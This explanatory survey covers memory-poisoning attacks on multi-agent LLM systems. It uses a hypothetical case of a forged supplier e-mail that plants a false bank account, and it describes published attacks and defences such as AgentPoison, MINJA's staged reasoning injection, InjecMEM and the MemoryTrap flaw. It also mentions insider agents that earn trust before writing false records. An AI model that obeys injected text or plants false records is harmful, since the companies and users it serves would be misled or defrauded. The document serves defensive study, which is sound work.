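# Attacks on the memory of multi-agent LLM systems: false records, leaked data and gradual degradation

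## How teams of AI agents store and share information

Attacks on the memory of multi-agent LLM systems use the records that AI agents keep of past work to mislead, spy on or degrade a team of agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. An agent is an LLM run in a loop with instructions, tools and usually a memory. The surrounding software gives the model a task, the model writes an action (such as a search, database query or email), and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the task ends.

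A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share stored information to do a task. *G-Memory* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as a directed graph. Each node is an agent with an underlying model, a role, a memory and a set of tools. Each edge is a channel that carries one agent's output to another as input, and the pattern of edges is the system's topology. In every round, an agent receives the user's request and the outputs of the agents that feed into it, and a last step merges the answers, for instance by majority vote. A shared store adds connections that this graph does not show, because an agent influences any agent that reads what it has written, even if there is no channel between them.

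A hypothetical company uses three agents to handle its purchasing paperwork. An intake agent reads e-mails from suppliers, including one called Northgate Paper, and notes the important details. A payments agent pays invoices, and a reporting agent summarises spending for the managers. Each agent has a private store that only it can read, and all three read a shared store. Because the payments agent needs facts about suppliers, a rule in the software "promotes" those facts, which means moving them from the intake agent's private store to the shared one.

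### Why the weights and the context window are not enough

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and it is impractical to retrain a model each time a fact changes, such as a supplier's phone number. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, a 2026 paper on agent memory, describes current agents as models with fixed weights plus editable text that the agents maintain themselves.

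Agents can also keep information in the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) lists windows from 128,000 to 10 million tokens and argues that larger ones only delay the problem. Months of conversation outgrow any window, and long before that, the one useful detail is surrounded by thousands of tokens about something else. Longer prompts also cost more. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that questions about long conversations took about 16,900 tokens each when the prompt included the whole conversation, and about 2,500 when it included only selected notes. Zhang and colleagues measured up to ten times as many tokens for a multi-agent system as for a single agent, which makes these problems worse for teams.

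Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger context window improves recall within a session, but nothing in it automatically survives the session or reaches another agent. Persistent memory, which does both, is information kept outside the model's weights and reused after the task or session that produced it. A record is one stored item of that memory, with any data about its source. Researchers have also tried storing memory inside the weights or in a model's internal states, but Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) find in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that separate, readable units outside the model are the most common form. The attacks covered here mostly concern those units.

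Current designs differ in what they treat as a record:

- Mem0, the system of Chhikara and colleagues, extracts short facts from conversations.
- A-Mem, the system of Xu and colleagues, writes linked notes, on the model of a card index.
- G-Memory, the system of Zhang and colleagues, is for teams, and keeps the agents' exchanges, the tasks behind them and general lessons in three connected layers.
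- File-based memory is plainer: the agent keeps notes in ordinary text files and opens or searches them when it needs them.

The last design is hard to delimit because any file that outlasts a session can work as memory, even if the designers did not think of it that way. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which some agents that had lost their dedicated memory interface passed goals to later agents through shared files.

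### The life of a record

Suppose that in January Northgate Paper e-mails the company to confirm that its bank account ends in 4417.

A memory record begins as a language model's summary of an event. In the 2025 version of Mem0, the model receives the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation, and extracts the facts that seem worth keeping. The text that the model summarizes can include writing by outsiders. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, builds each write from a log of the whole session: the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and everything the tools returned, such as an e-mail that the agent opened.

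Next the software indexes the record so that it can retrieve the record later. An A-Mem note holds the original content, a timestamp, links to related notes, and keywords, tags and a description written by a language model. A smaller model, called an encoder, then converts the content, keywords, tags and description into a list of numbers called a vector, or embedding. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.

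Retrieval means selecting stored records and placing them in an agent's prompt. The usual method encodes the current task in the same way and compares it with every record by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

Here q is the query's vector, r is a record's vector, q · r is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |q| is the length of q. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software ranks the records by this score and keeps the top k.

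Real vectors have hundreds of entries with no plain meaning. This small example uses three, which stand roughly for "Northgate Paper", "payments" and "dates". The payments agent has to pay a Northgate invoice due on Friday, and its query has the vector (2, 2, 1), whose length is 3.

| Record | Vector | Length | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate Paper's bank account ends in 4417 | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 14 / 15 = 0.93 |
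| Northgate Paper delivered late in March | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 11 / 15 = 0.73 |
| The spending report is due on the first Monday | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 / 3 = 0.33 |

With k = 2, the prompt includes the account number and the late delivery but not the report date. (Xu and colleagues mostly use k = 10.) The formula contains no term for whether a record is true, who supplied it or when. Some systems add signals that improve relevance but not accuracy. G-Memory also retrieves past tasks linked to the best matches, and a 2026 redesign of Mem0 combines similarity with matches on keywords and names.

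The retrieved text then joins the task. Hu and colleagues write an agent's choice of action as

a = π(o, m, Q)

where o is what the agent currently observes, m the retrieved memory, Q the task, and π the model's way of turning all three into an action. In *MemoryDojo* the software simply puts the retrieved records in front of the user's request. The model receives one continuous text, part of it written minutes ago by an employee and part of it weeks ago by another agent.

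Once the payments agent has paid the invoice, it stores its own record, derived from the January fact: "invoice paid, account ending in 4417". The January fact can also spread through promotion to a shared store or when one agent repeats it in a message to another.

Memory systems differ in how they handle new information. The 2025 version of Mem0 fetches the ten stored facts most similar to each new one, and a language model decides whether to add the new fact, update an old one, delete an old one that the new one contradicts, or change nothing. The company behind Mem0 has since dropped this step. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that overwriting and deleting sometimes destroyed information that mattered later, so the new version only adds facts and would keep both an old address and a new one. It also gives statements by the agent the same weight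 as statements by the user. In A-Mem, when a new note arrives, a model may rewrite the descriptions, keywords and tags of the existing notes most similar to it. The rewritten notes replace the earlier ones, so a record can change even when the thing it describes has not.

Deleting an item may not remove every trace of it. Lin and colleagues list dialogue logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores among the places where traces can survive.

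### Facts, episodes and procedures

Researchers classify records by their content, using terms borrowed from psychology. Semantic memory holds facts, such as Northgate's account number. Episodic memory holds particular events, such as the payments agent paying an invoice on 3 March after a query about the total. Procedural memory holds how to do things, such as matching an invoice to its order before paying. Usage varies, and Hu and colleagues prefer "factual" memory for facts and "experiential" memory for what an agent learns by carrying out tasks.

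Agents can convert one type of memory record into another. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that handles customer returns, where each request is an episode. After hundreds of requests, the agent may condense the pattern into a rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement, and it consults that rule from then on. According to the paper, the hard question is what policy should determine when an episode becomes general knowledge.

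*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists what such records contain in LLMA-Mem, the paper's memory system for teams. An episode includes the agent's identity, the time, the task, the team, the actions taken, the outcome, the surrounding circumstances, the lessons drawn and links to related procedures. A procedure includes its owner, title, content, dates, source episodes and two counts, s for successful uses and f for failed ones. The system computes the procedure's reliability as s / (s + f), so a procedure with 18 successes and 2 failures scores 0.9. The score depends on what the system counts as success. If the invented company counted every completed transfer as a success, a payment to the wrong account would raise the score.

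LLMA-Mem also has transactive memory, which holds what the system has learned about which agents are good at which tasks and which combinations have worked. A false entry there would misdirect work even if it contained no false information about suppliers or invoices.

### Private and shared stores

Wu and colleagues distinguish three ways to arrange memory. With local memory, each agent has its own store, and the others learn what it contains only through messages. With shared memory, all agents write to and read from a common pool. With hybrid memory, agents keep episodes private but put procedures and team statistics in a shared store. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) judge in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that most real systems fall between full sharing and full separation, as the invented company's system does.

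Agents that share a memory store can reuse each other's work. But according to Yu and colleagues, they can also overwrite each other's records, read outdated information or rely on different versions of the same fact. Separate stores avoid some of these problems, but their contents diverge over time. Hardware engineers have exact rules for when one processor's write becomes visible to another, but Yu and colleagues find no equivalent for agents. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes four failures of shared stores, all of which can happen without an attacker: disclosure to unauthorized agents, the spread of outdated records, unresolved contradictions, and the loss of information about where a record came from.

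In the hybrid arrangement, agents share condensed material but keep the episodes behind it in private stores. An agent that reads a shared procedure may therefore see a link to the source episodes but have no direct access to them. Some designs compensate by recording the origin, or provenance, of each record. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such design, Collaborative Memory, which labels every entry with the source agent, the resources it used and the time.

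### Prompt injection, poisoned documents and poisoned memory

Three attacks put hostile text in front of a model, and they are easy to confuse.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction although no authorised person gave it. Yang and colleagues use an e-mail that misrepresents a user's preference and asks the agent to forward outgoing invoices to an outside address. An agent without memory that follows the e-mail may leak one invoice, but the effect ends with the session.

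In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. An attacker can poison the collection by getting a false document into it, such as a forged page in a supplier handbook. In the classic case, other people maintain the collection and the agent only reads it. Hu and colleagues warn that such collections are now harder to distinguish from agent memory, because some retrieval systems update themselves as they run.

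Memory poisoning means causing false or malicious content to be stored so that it influences later tasks. When the attack starts from an e-mail or a web page, the agent writes the harmful record itself, in its own words, and the record remains even if the original disappears. If the agent has memory, the instruction in Yang and colleagues' example may become a stored preference that applies to all future invoices. Lin and colleagues argue that defences against the other two attacks mostly work within one session or one retrieval, so they do not fully cover an attack that begins in one session and takes effect in another.

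An attacker can poison a memory without prompt injection, though that is a common method. In the invented company, an attacker who can only send e-mail writes to the intake agent as Northgate Paper, a supplier, and claims that its bank details have changed. The message contains a false statement of a kind that suppliers also make truthfully, and no instruction to the model. The intake agent summarises it as the fact that Northgate's account ends in 9032 from June, and omits that the only evidence was an unverified e-mail. The promotion rule then moves the record to the shared store.

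When the next Northgate invoice falls due, the payments agent sends the same query as before. Suppose the false record has the vector (3, 6, 2), which has length 7. Its similarity to the query is 20 / 21, or 0.95, slightly above the 0.93 of the true account number. With k = 2, both records go into the prompt and the record of the late delivery drops out. If the store only adds records, the payments agent sees two account numbers, and the false one appears newer. If the store deletes contradicted facts, the true number may already be gone. If the agent pays the false account, it stores a record of the payment. At the end of the month, the reporting agent lists the sum under Northgate Paper in a summary that also goes into the shared store.

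## Who can attack an agent team's memory, and how this differs from attacking one model

The attacker in the Northgate example can only send e-mail to the company. Someone who had stolen a database password or controlled one of the three agents could more easily plant the same false account number. Security researchers describe these differences with a threat model, which sets out what an attacker can reach, what they know and what they want. Papers on agent memory make very different assumptions on all three points, so a high attack success rate may be due more to the abilities a paper assumes the attacker has than to weaknesses in the system.

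### What the attacker can reach

The strongest attackers can write directly to the memory store. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending persistent agent memory, lists three ways to get this access: a misconfigured database, database commands injected through an input field, and a stolen backup that still accepts new entries. In *SMSR*, the attacker can add records without logging in but cannot change or delete existing ones. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which studies forged records of an agent's past reasoning, also assumes write access.

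The other attacker in *SMSR* is an ordinary logged-in user, who can plant records without breaking in, simply by talking to the agent, up to t records in one campaign. The paper calls a memory system secure for a pair of numbers (t, δ) if such an attacker obtains a malicious response with probability at most δ. If a system is secure for t = 5 and δ = 0.1, an attacker who plants five records has at most a 10% chance of obtaining a malicious response, but the guarantee does not cover an attacker who plants six.

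Outside attackers have less access. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot read or edit the memory, change the agent's standing instructions, pose as the user or watch the model's intermediate steps. This attacker can only place text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, a document, an e-mail or the output of a tool. The false Northgate Paper is an example of such text. For the attack to work, the agent must write something to memory, the stored content must be what the attacker wanted, and a later task must retrieve it, all without further help from the attacker.

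Dash and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that attackers can access memory directly, which limits how far the results apply to real deployments. Torra and Bras-Amorós (2026), in *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems*, quote an earlier paper's defence of that assumption, which is that a third party may host an agent's memory, or that an agent may rely on a knowledge base nobody has verified. Both arrangements are plausible, but results that depend on them apply poorly to a company that runs its own memory store and restricts access to it.

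The remaining position, membership of the team, exists only in multi-agent systems. An insider agent is a legitimate member that is malicious or under an attacker's control. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker one or a few agents that look harmless. These agents can write false "experience" during normal work or put records directly into any store they can reach. They cannot edit the other agents' private stores or change who may talk to whom. In the main experiments the attacker controls three of the eight agents, a large share that would correspond to one of the three agents in the invented company.

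An insider may become hostile only after it has joined the team. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes an agent that behaves well for a long period, builds trust, and only then begins to write false records. A check when the agent joined would not detect this attack.

### What the attacker knows

Both attackers in *SMSR* know the encoder, the agent's architecture and the retrieval method, and lack only a secret key that the defence uses. Knowing the encoder helps because the attacker can compute how closely a planned record will match a likely query before planting it. Dash and colleagues instead assume an attacker who does not know which model the agent uses or what its memory contains, and who works from public documentation and the agent's visible behaviour.

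Torra and Bras-Amorós examine the assumptions behind AgentPoison, an attack from 2024. Its formal model is a union of two sets,

D_poison = D_clean ∪ A

where D_clean is the genuine database and A is the set of records that the attacker adds. The attacker wants the agent to take a harmful action when a query contains a chosen trigger, and to behave normally on every other query, so that nobody notices. Torra and Bras-Amorós stress that this model treats the clean database as known. If its owner encrypts it, the attacker no longer knows what the planted records have to compete with.

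An attacker can learn about a team's software more easily than its future tasks, but some attacks require less knowledge of those tasks than others. AgentPoison needs its trigger to appear in a later query. The attack in *SMSR* only needs some future user to ask a question related in meaning to the planted record. The e-mail attacker in the invented company relies on business routine, since Northgate sends invoices and an agent will eventually look up how to pay Northgate. This attacker cannot foresee whether the planted record will outrank the true one, as it did by 0.95 to 0.93, or whether the store deletes facts that a newer one contradicts. A blind attack is therefore much more promising against a task that recurs every month than against a rare one.

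### What the attacker wants

Security engineers sort goals into integrity, confidentiality and availability. A payment to the account ending in 9032 is an integrity failure because the system still works but makes a wrong decision.

An attack on confidentiality aims to extract private records and may not require a false record. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) reviews studies in which agents disclosed sensitive user data from their memory. It notes that this exposure grows with use, because a long-running agent gathers traces of many people's tasks.

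Availability means that the system keeps working. An attacker could fill the shared store with so many conflicting account numbers that the payments agent stopped paying suppliers, or that employees stopped trusting it. Dash and colleagues say poisoning could undermine an agent's reliance on its stored knowledge.

Experiments do not always distinguish between these goals. Xiong and colleagues measure damage as the share of non-attacking agents' final answers in which the agent had retrieved a poisoned record and failed the task. This measure counts a failure the same way whether the agent chose the attacker's answer or was merely confused, although for a company, paying a thief and paying a bill late are very different losses.

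### Memory links

Xiong and colleagues offer the most exact description of how a record travels through a team. Their starting point is a communication graph like the one in G-Memory, written G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E contains the pairs that can exchange messages. The new part concerns the records. A record is a pair of text and metadata,

m = (x, μ), with μ = (σ, p, ℓ, φ)

The text x may enter a prompt. The scope σ is private, shared or blocked, p is the provenance, and ℓ is the record's current status, such as active or quarantined. The scores φ, which a defence maintains, cover risk, trust and usefulness. The software does not pass all of this metadata to the model that reads x, but it may include a few details about the record's origin.

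Each operation on a record creates a memory link, which Xiong and colleagues write as an event

e = (u, v, m, a, t)

in which record m passes from source u to target v through action a at time t. The action is a write, retrieval, promotion, reuse or update, and the source and target can each be an agent or a store. A sequence of such events is a memory-link path.

Suppose that the invented company allows messages in one direction only, from the payments agent to the reporting agent. E then contains a single pair. The false record about Northgate's account takes this path, with t in days:

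| Day | Action | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write | intake agent | intake agent's private store |
| 1 | promote | intake agent's private store | shared store |
| 24 | retrieve | shared store | payments agent |

The payments agent's use of the record on day 24 also counts as reuse, because that agent did not write the record. The path runs from the intake agent to the payments agent, and that pair is not in E. A guard that watched for messages between the two would find none. Even if the company switched off the intake agent on day 10, the payment on day 24 would still go to the wrong account.

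A path can also run against the direction of the messages. If the reporting agent repeats the number 9032 in its monthly summary and the payments agent retrieves that summary in July, the reporting agent has influenced the payments agent without having a channel to send it anything.

The payments agent's own note, "invoice paid, account ending in 9032", is a new record with its own path. Only the provenance field connects it to the original e-mail, and if the software leaves that field empty, the two paths look unrelated. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes reliable provenance data. The formalism also doesn't distinguish true records from false ones, since the genuine account number took the same route in January. A path shows which agents a record could have influenced, which is useful once someone has discovered that the record is false.

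Xiong and colleagues, who propose their own defence at the memory links, also adapted six existing guards that inspect communication between agents and tested them on teams with poisoned memory. The results depended heavily on the model. On exam questions with a Gemma model and no defence, 75.1% of the non-attacking agents' final answers had drawn on a poisoned record and failed. With the six guards, the figure was between 74.2% and 87.7%, so the guards barely helped or made things worse. With a larger Qwen model, the same guards cut the figure from 51.4% to between 5.6% and 11.0%. Inspecting messages can evidently help even when the harmful record spreads through memory, perhaps because misled agents repeat the false claim in discussion.

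### One model, one agent with memory, and a team

Much of the danger of memory poisoning comes with memory alone, though papers on agent teams often present it as a new danger that comes from splitting a system across several agents. When Dash and colleagues tested two single-agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, about half of the attacks succeeded on average.

A weakness in a commercial product also allowed persistent and delayed effects with only one agent involved. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes the weakness, called MemoryTrap, in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026). Researchers at Cisco found it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer copied a software project, let the agent help, and approved its suggestion to install some missing components. Malicious content from the project then reached the agent's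 persistent memory and global configuration, where it could shape later sessions, even after a restart or in unrelated projects. Anthropic later removed user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model treats as highly trusted.

The table compares the three situations.

| | Model without persistent memory | Single agent with memory | Team with a shared store |
|---|---|---|---|
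| Duration of the effect | Until the session ends | Until someone removes the record | Until someone removes it and its descendants from every store |
| Who can be harmed | People affected by the current session | People affected by the agent's later tasks | Also agents that never met the attacker, and the people they serve |
| Apparent author of the false claim | Often still visible in the prompt | The agent itself | A teammate |
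| Extra attackers | None | Anyone who can write to the store | Also any member of the team |

Compared with attacking one model, attacking a team's memory most obviously adds victims who never had contact with the attacker. Xiong and colleagues argue that promotion separates the point of injection from the agent that is harmed, which makes detection harder. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* makes a similar point about stores shared across sessions, users or services, where many later tasks can reuse one poisoned write. This effect depends more on how many parties read the store than on how many agents there are. Even with a single customer-service agent, one customer can poison the answers another receives if the agent keeps one memory for all its users. Dash and colleagues exclude that case from their study and treat it as a stronger threat model.

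Unlike a single agent, a team can divide powers among its members. The invented company's intake agent reads mail from strangers but cannot pay anyone, while the payments agent can pay but reads no mail. This is a sensible precaution because the agent most exposed to hostile text has the least power to do damage. The shared store partly undoes it by letting a claim from a stranger's e-mail reach the payments agent, even though the stranger has no access to that agent. A single agent that both reads mail and pays invoices has no such boundary.

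Authorship gets lost in single agents too. Dash and colleagues say that one of the basic weaknesses of language models is that they cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from when text from several sources shares one prompt. Each additional agent adds a step where the origin can be lost. Torra and Bras-Amorós recommend cryptographic signatures, which prove who wrote a record and reveal later tampering. A signature on the Northgate record would prove that the intake agent wrote it, but not who wrote the e-mail.

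A lone agent can mistake a forged record for its own past reasoning, which is how the attack in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* works. In a team, an agent can also trust a false record because it seems to have the backing of other agents. For example, a prompt in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a study of insider attacks, introduces shared records as the team's verified successes.

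Cleaning up is also more work. After the false payment, the number 9032 may be in the intake agent's private store, the shared store, the payments agent's record and the monthly summary. If someone deletes only the shared record, the number can return from any of the other three.

None of this establishes how much worse off a team is than a single agent. Xiong and colleagues compared defences within teams, but did not compare a team with a single agent that had the same memory. A larger team did not necessarily have a higher proportion of damaged answers, either. In a test with no defence and a fixed share of attackers, 26.5% of answers were damaged after three rounds with 30 agents, and 24.3% with 50. The absolute number of damaged answers would still be higher in the larger team.

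### When teammates can catch the error

Several agents can also check one another, which a lone agent cannot do. Suppose three agents judge a change of bank details from separate evidence. One looks at the signed contract, one at past payments, and one asks an employee to telephone the supplier on a number already on file. If each wrongly accepts a false change in one case out of five, and their errors are independent, the probability that a majority accepts it is

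3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

which is about half the error rate of one agent. If all three look up the same shared record instead, they make the same mistake together and the probability stays at 0.2. Adding more agents would not help. Reasoning harder would not help much either, because nobody can work out a supplier's account number from general knowledge.

Torra and Bras-Amorós discuss a related idea from database research, in which several servers hold encoded copies of the same information. A reader can recover the correct data even if a small number of servers send false answers. The protection weakens if servers collude. It also requires the original to be correct. If the company promoted the false Northgate record before making the copies, every honest server would return 9032. An honest majority can also fail, as in the exam-question results, where honest agents outnumbered the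 attackers by five to three and most of their answers still failed with the Gemma model.

### How existing risk lists classify these attacks

Torra and Bras-Amorós define memory poisoning as a malicious agent deliberately modifying another agent's memory to do harm. This definition fits an insider well but fits the Northgate e-mail less well, because the attacker there may be a person with an ordinary mail account, and the agent that writes the false record is honest. Torra and Bras-Amorós also think that existing security techniques, such as signatures and encryption, can solve much of the problem, but that the risks arising from interactions between agents are less studied and harder to formalise.

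In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published its first Top 10 for agentic applications, the list for 2026. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises entry ASI06, "Memory and Context Poisoning", as poisoned memory, retrieval collections or embeddings that influence an agent's future behaviour. The entry therefore also covers the poisoned documents that the previous section kept separate. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, an account of the launch by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), emphasises that poisoning takes effect long after the first interaction. Other entries cover abuse of identities and privileges (ASI03), insecure messages between agents (ASI07) and failures that cascade from one agent to others (ASI08).

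The Northgate attack falls into two of these categories, ASI06 for the false write and ASI08 for the chain of consequences. ASI07 would apply if the attacker had forged a message from the intake agent, but the record travelled through a store. Interpretations differ on how much of this path ASI06 covers on its own. *OWASP ASI06*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes the spread of contaminated memory between cooperating agents, while OWASP's article on MemoryTrap calls persistence the core issue and uses a single agent as its example. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, likewise describes a lasting change in the behaviour of "the target agent".

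Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) focus on agent teams in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, which lists 193 threats in nine categories, with separate categories for memory poisoning, data leakage, identity and provenance, and the exploitation of trust. They had a language model generate about 1,700 candidate threats and explain why each differed from known risks, using single, stateless models as the comparison. A certified practitioner then reviewed the results. Any attack on persistent memory, including MemoryTrap, counts as new when compared with a stateless model, so the length of the list is weak evidence that teams face special threats.

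Nguyen and colleagues also scored 16 security frameworks against the 193 threats. OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Data leakage was among the least covered categories, averaging 1.34 on a three-point scale, where they expected at least 2. They report that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's overall figure unless the two statements measure coverage differently.

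## How false information gets into an agent's memory

The false Northgate record got into the store because the intake agent judged an e-mail worth recording. An attacker who can only send text depends on that judgement, unlike one with write access to the store. Research papers use "attack success" both for getting a false record stored and for changing what the agent does later, though an attack that often achieves one can rarely achieve the other.

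### Writing directly to the store

In AgentPoison, a 2024 attack by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, the attacker writes records directly into the agent's memory or document collection. Each record pairs an example input containing a trigger (a short sequence of words) with a harmful action as the output. The attacker designs the trigger so that the agent will retrieve these records for any query that contains it. The agent treats stored cases as worked examples, so it tends to copy the harmful action when it retrieves one of these records.

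AgentPoison shows what a false record can do once it is in the memory store, but it assumes the attacker can already write to the store. The attack also requires a later query that contains the trigger.

### Asking ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account. The attacker asks questions and reads the answers, and the agent writes the harmful records itself. The attack works only if the agent saves past questions together with its reasoning and all users share one memory store.

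In Dong and colleagues' medical example, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The agent has no reason to look up B when someone asks about A, so the attacker adds a false explanation of why B's file is the right one. The agent repeats this explanation at the start of its reasoning and then looks up B. The researchers call the repeated explanation "bridging steps" because it connects the question to the wrong file. The agent saves the question and the reasoning as a past case.

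That case is still unlikely to be retrieved for a real user, because retrieval compares questions and a clinician's question would not resemble one with a long explanation attached. The attacker therefore asks again several times, each time with less of the explanation. The agent retrieves its own earlier cases as examples, so it keeps producing the false step even as the explanation disappears. The final record contains a normal question about A and reasoning that leads to B. When a real user asks about A, the agent retrieves such records and imitates them.

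The agents in this study save a case only after the user gives feedback. That is a weak safeguard here, because the attacker is the one who gives feedback on the poisoned cases.

Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a hospital records agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to inject a record succeeded, and 76.8% of the attacks produced the intended false reasoning.

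### What changes when the store is not empty

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, summarise MINJA's results as over 95% injection success, and over 70% attack success on most datasets. They object that the original tests used memory stores that held very little. They repeated the attack on a hospital-records agent, using one pair of patients and 50 versions of the false explanation. The store started either empty or with six genuine records, two about the targeted patient and four that were general health queries.

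| Genuine records at the start | Records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records were enough to almost stop the attack, but the attack regained some of its effectiveness when the agent read more records per question. Sending four attack queries instead of two made no significant difference.

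The agent's retrieval method explains much of this. It ranks stored questions by edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. If a genuine question about patient A differs from the new one by 20 characters, and the attacker's question carries 60 extra characters of false explanation, the genuine question ranks higher. An agent that retrieves only three records may then miss the poisoned one. In the last row of the table, the six genuine records and four attack queries total ten, so an agent that retrieved ten records may have read nearly the whole store. GPT-4o-mini still gave the wrong patient's data less often than with an empty store, so the genuine records probably also helped by serving as counterexamples.

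The experiment is small and may not test MINJA fairly. The stored attack questions seem to have kept part of the false explanation, whereas MINJA's full procedure ends with a question that contains none of it and so looks much more like a real one. The injection figures are also hard to interpret because they vary with how many records the agent retrieves, which should not affect a measure of writing to memory alone. For GPT-4o-mini, injection success fell from 100% to 27% when genuine records were present and returned to 100% when the agent retrieved ten records.

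Having millions of records would not necessarily make a hospital system much harder to attack, although Sunil and colleagues expect it to. A planted record competes with genuine records that resemble the victim's question, and even a very large store may contain hardly any about a patient who arrived yesterday.

*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested MINJA against stores with 2,000 genuine records. When the store kept all text word for word, MINJA succeeded on 45% of the test questions for a personal assistant, 6% for a medical one and 29% for a financial one. The researchers were promoting a rival attack, and by default they allowed one planted record, although MINJA is designed to plant several. In a separate test with 8,000 genuine records, adding more poisoned records made MINJA's records easier to retrieve. But the poisoned records also surfaced in answers to unrelated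 questions, and with four of them the agent's accuracy on those questions fell below 20%, a drop that somebody would notice.

MINJA's 76.8% therefore better reflects what an attacker can achieve against a nearly empty store than against a system that has been running for a year. An agent is most vulnerable when its store is new or when it meets a new kind of question.

Sunil and colleagues also tried to keep poisoned records out with trust scores. Their software scored each candidate record from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent's code was safe, whether it fitted the question, and whether the answer matched the known correct one, which a live system usually would not have. They then sent 101 attack queries, using the same model as both agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 records reached the scoring step, and the software rejected them all, including the genuine ones, so the memory stayed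 empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the software accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. A second filter at retrieval could not have helped, since the poisoned and genuine records had the same score. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the score measured the model's confidence, which a well-phrased attack can also raise.

### A single message

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sends the agent only one message. The attacker picks a topic, such as health, and an output that the agent should give whenever somebody asks about it. One part of the message covers the topic broadly, so that the memory system files the record under that topic and retrieves it later. The other part is a short string that pushes the model towards the chosen output, wherever the string appears in a long prompt.

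The attacker needs the weights of the agent's language model to compute that string. InjecMEM requires less contact with the agent than MINJA does, but far more knowledge of its model. Assuming the attacker has the weights is reasonable for an agent built on an openly published model, but much less so for one built on a closed model.

The main tests used MemoryOS, a memory system with short-, mid- and long-term layers, and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The agent retrieved the planted record for 46.5% of the questions on the topic, and when it did so, it gave the attacker's output 76.6% of the time. The overall rate is the product:

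0.465 × 0.766 = 0.356

On MemGPT, another memory system, the overall rate was 18.1%. The planted record also became harder to find as the store grew. The agent retrieved it for about 61% of first questions on the topic, but only about 35% of the first fifty. Tian and colleagues added only conversations on other topics after the attack, so the planted record had fewer similar records to compete with.

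The string rarely worked on models other than the one it was made for. It succeeded in 78.4% of retrievals on the 7-billion-parameter model and in none on the 3- and 14-billion versions from the same family. A string computed for both the 1.5- and 7-billion versions succeeded in 64.2% of retrievals on the 14-billion version. An attacker with access only to small published models can therefore still threaten a larger model from the same family. InjecMEM also relies on a memory store that keeps the original wording of messages. Tian and colleagues leave systems that rewrite messages before storing them for future work.

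### Text that the agent reads by itself

Many attackers cannot talk to the agent, but they can publish a web page or send a document. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied this case with current models in *Hidden in Memory*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML. The attacker hides text in a document, web page, e-mail or code repository that the user later gives to an assistant. The text is meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The assistant then doesn't use the memory until a related conversation. The researchers used one template for all documents and all false memories, so the attacker did not need to tailor anything to the victim.

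The test of memory writing used 700 pairs, each combining a document from one of 15 kinds of source with a false memory. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned preferences, beliefs or style of conversation, and in 200 it concerned actions, such as how to run a program or where to send a file. Two arrangements were tested: the assistant saved memories itself, or a separate program, the memory manager, read the conversation and decided what to keep. A write counted only if a language model judged that the stored text preserved the attacker's meaning.

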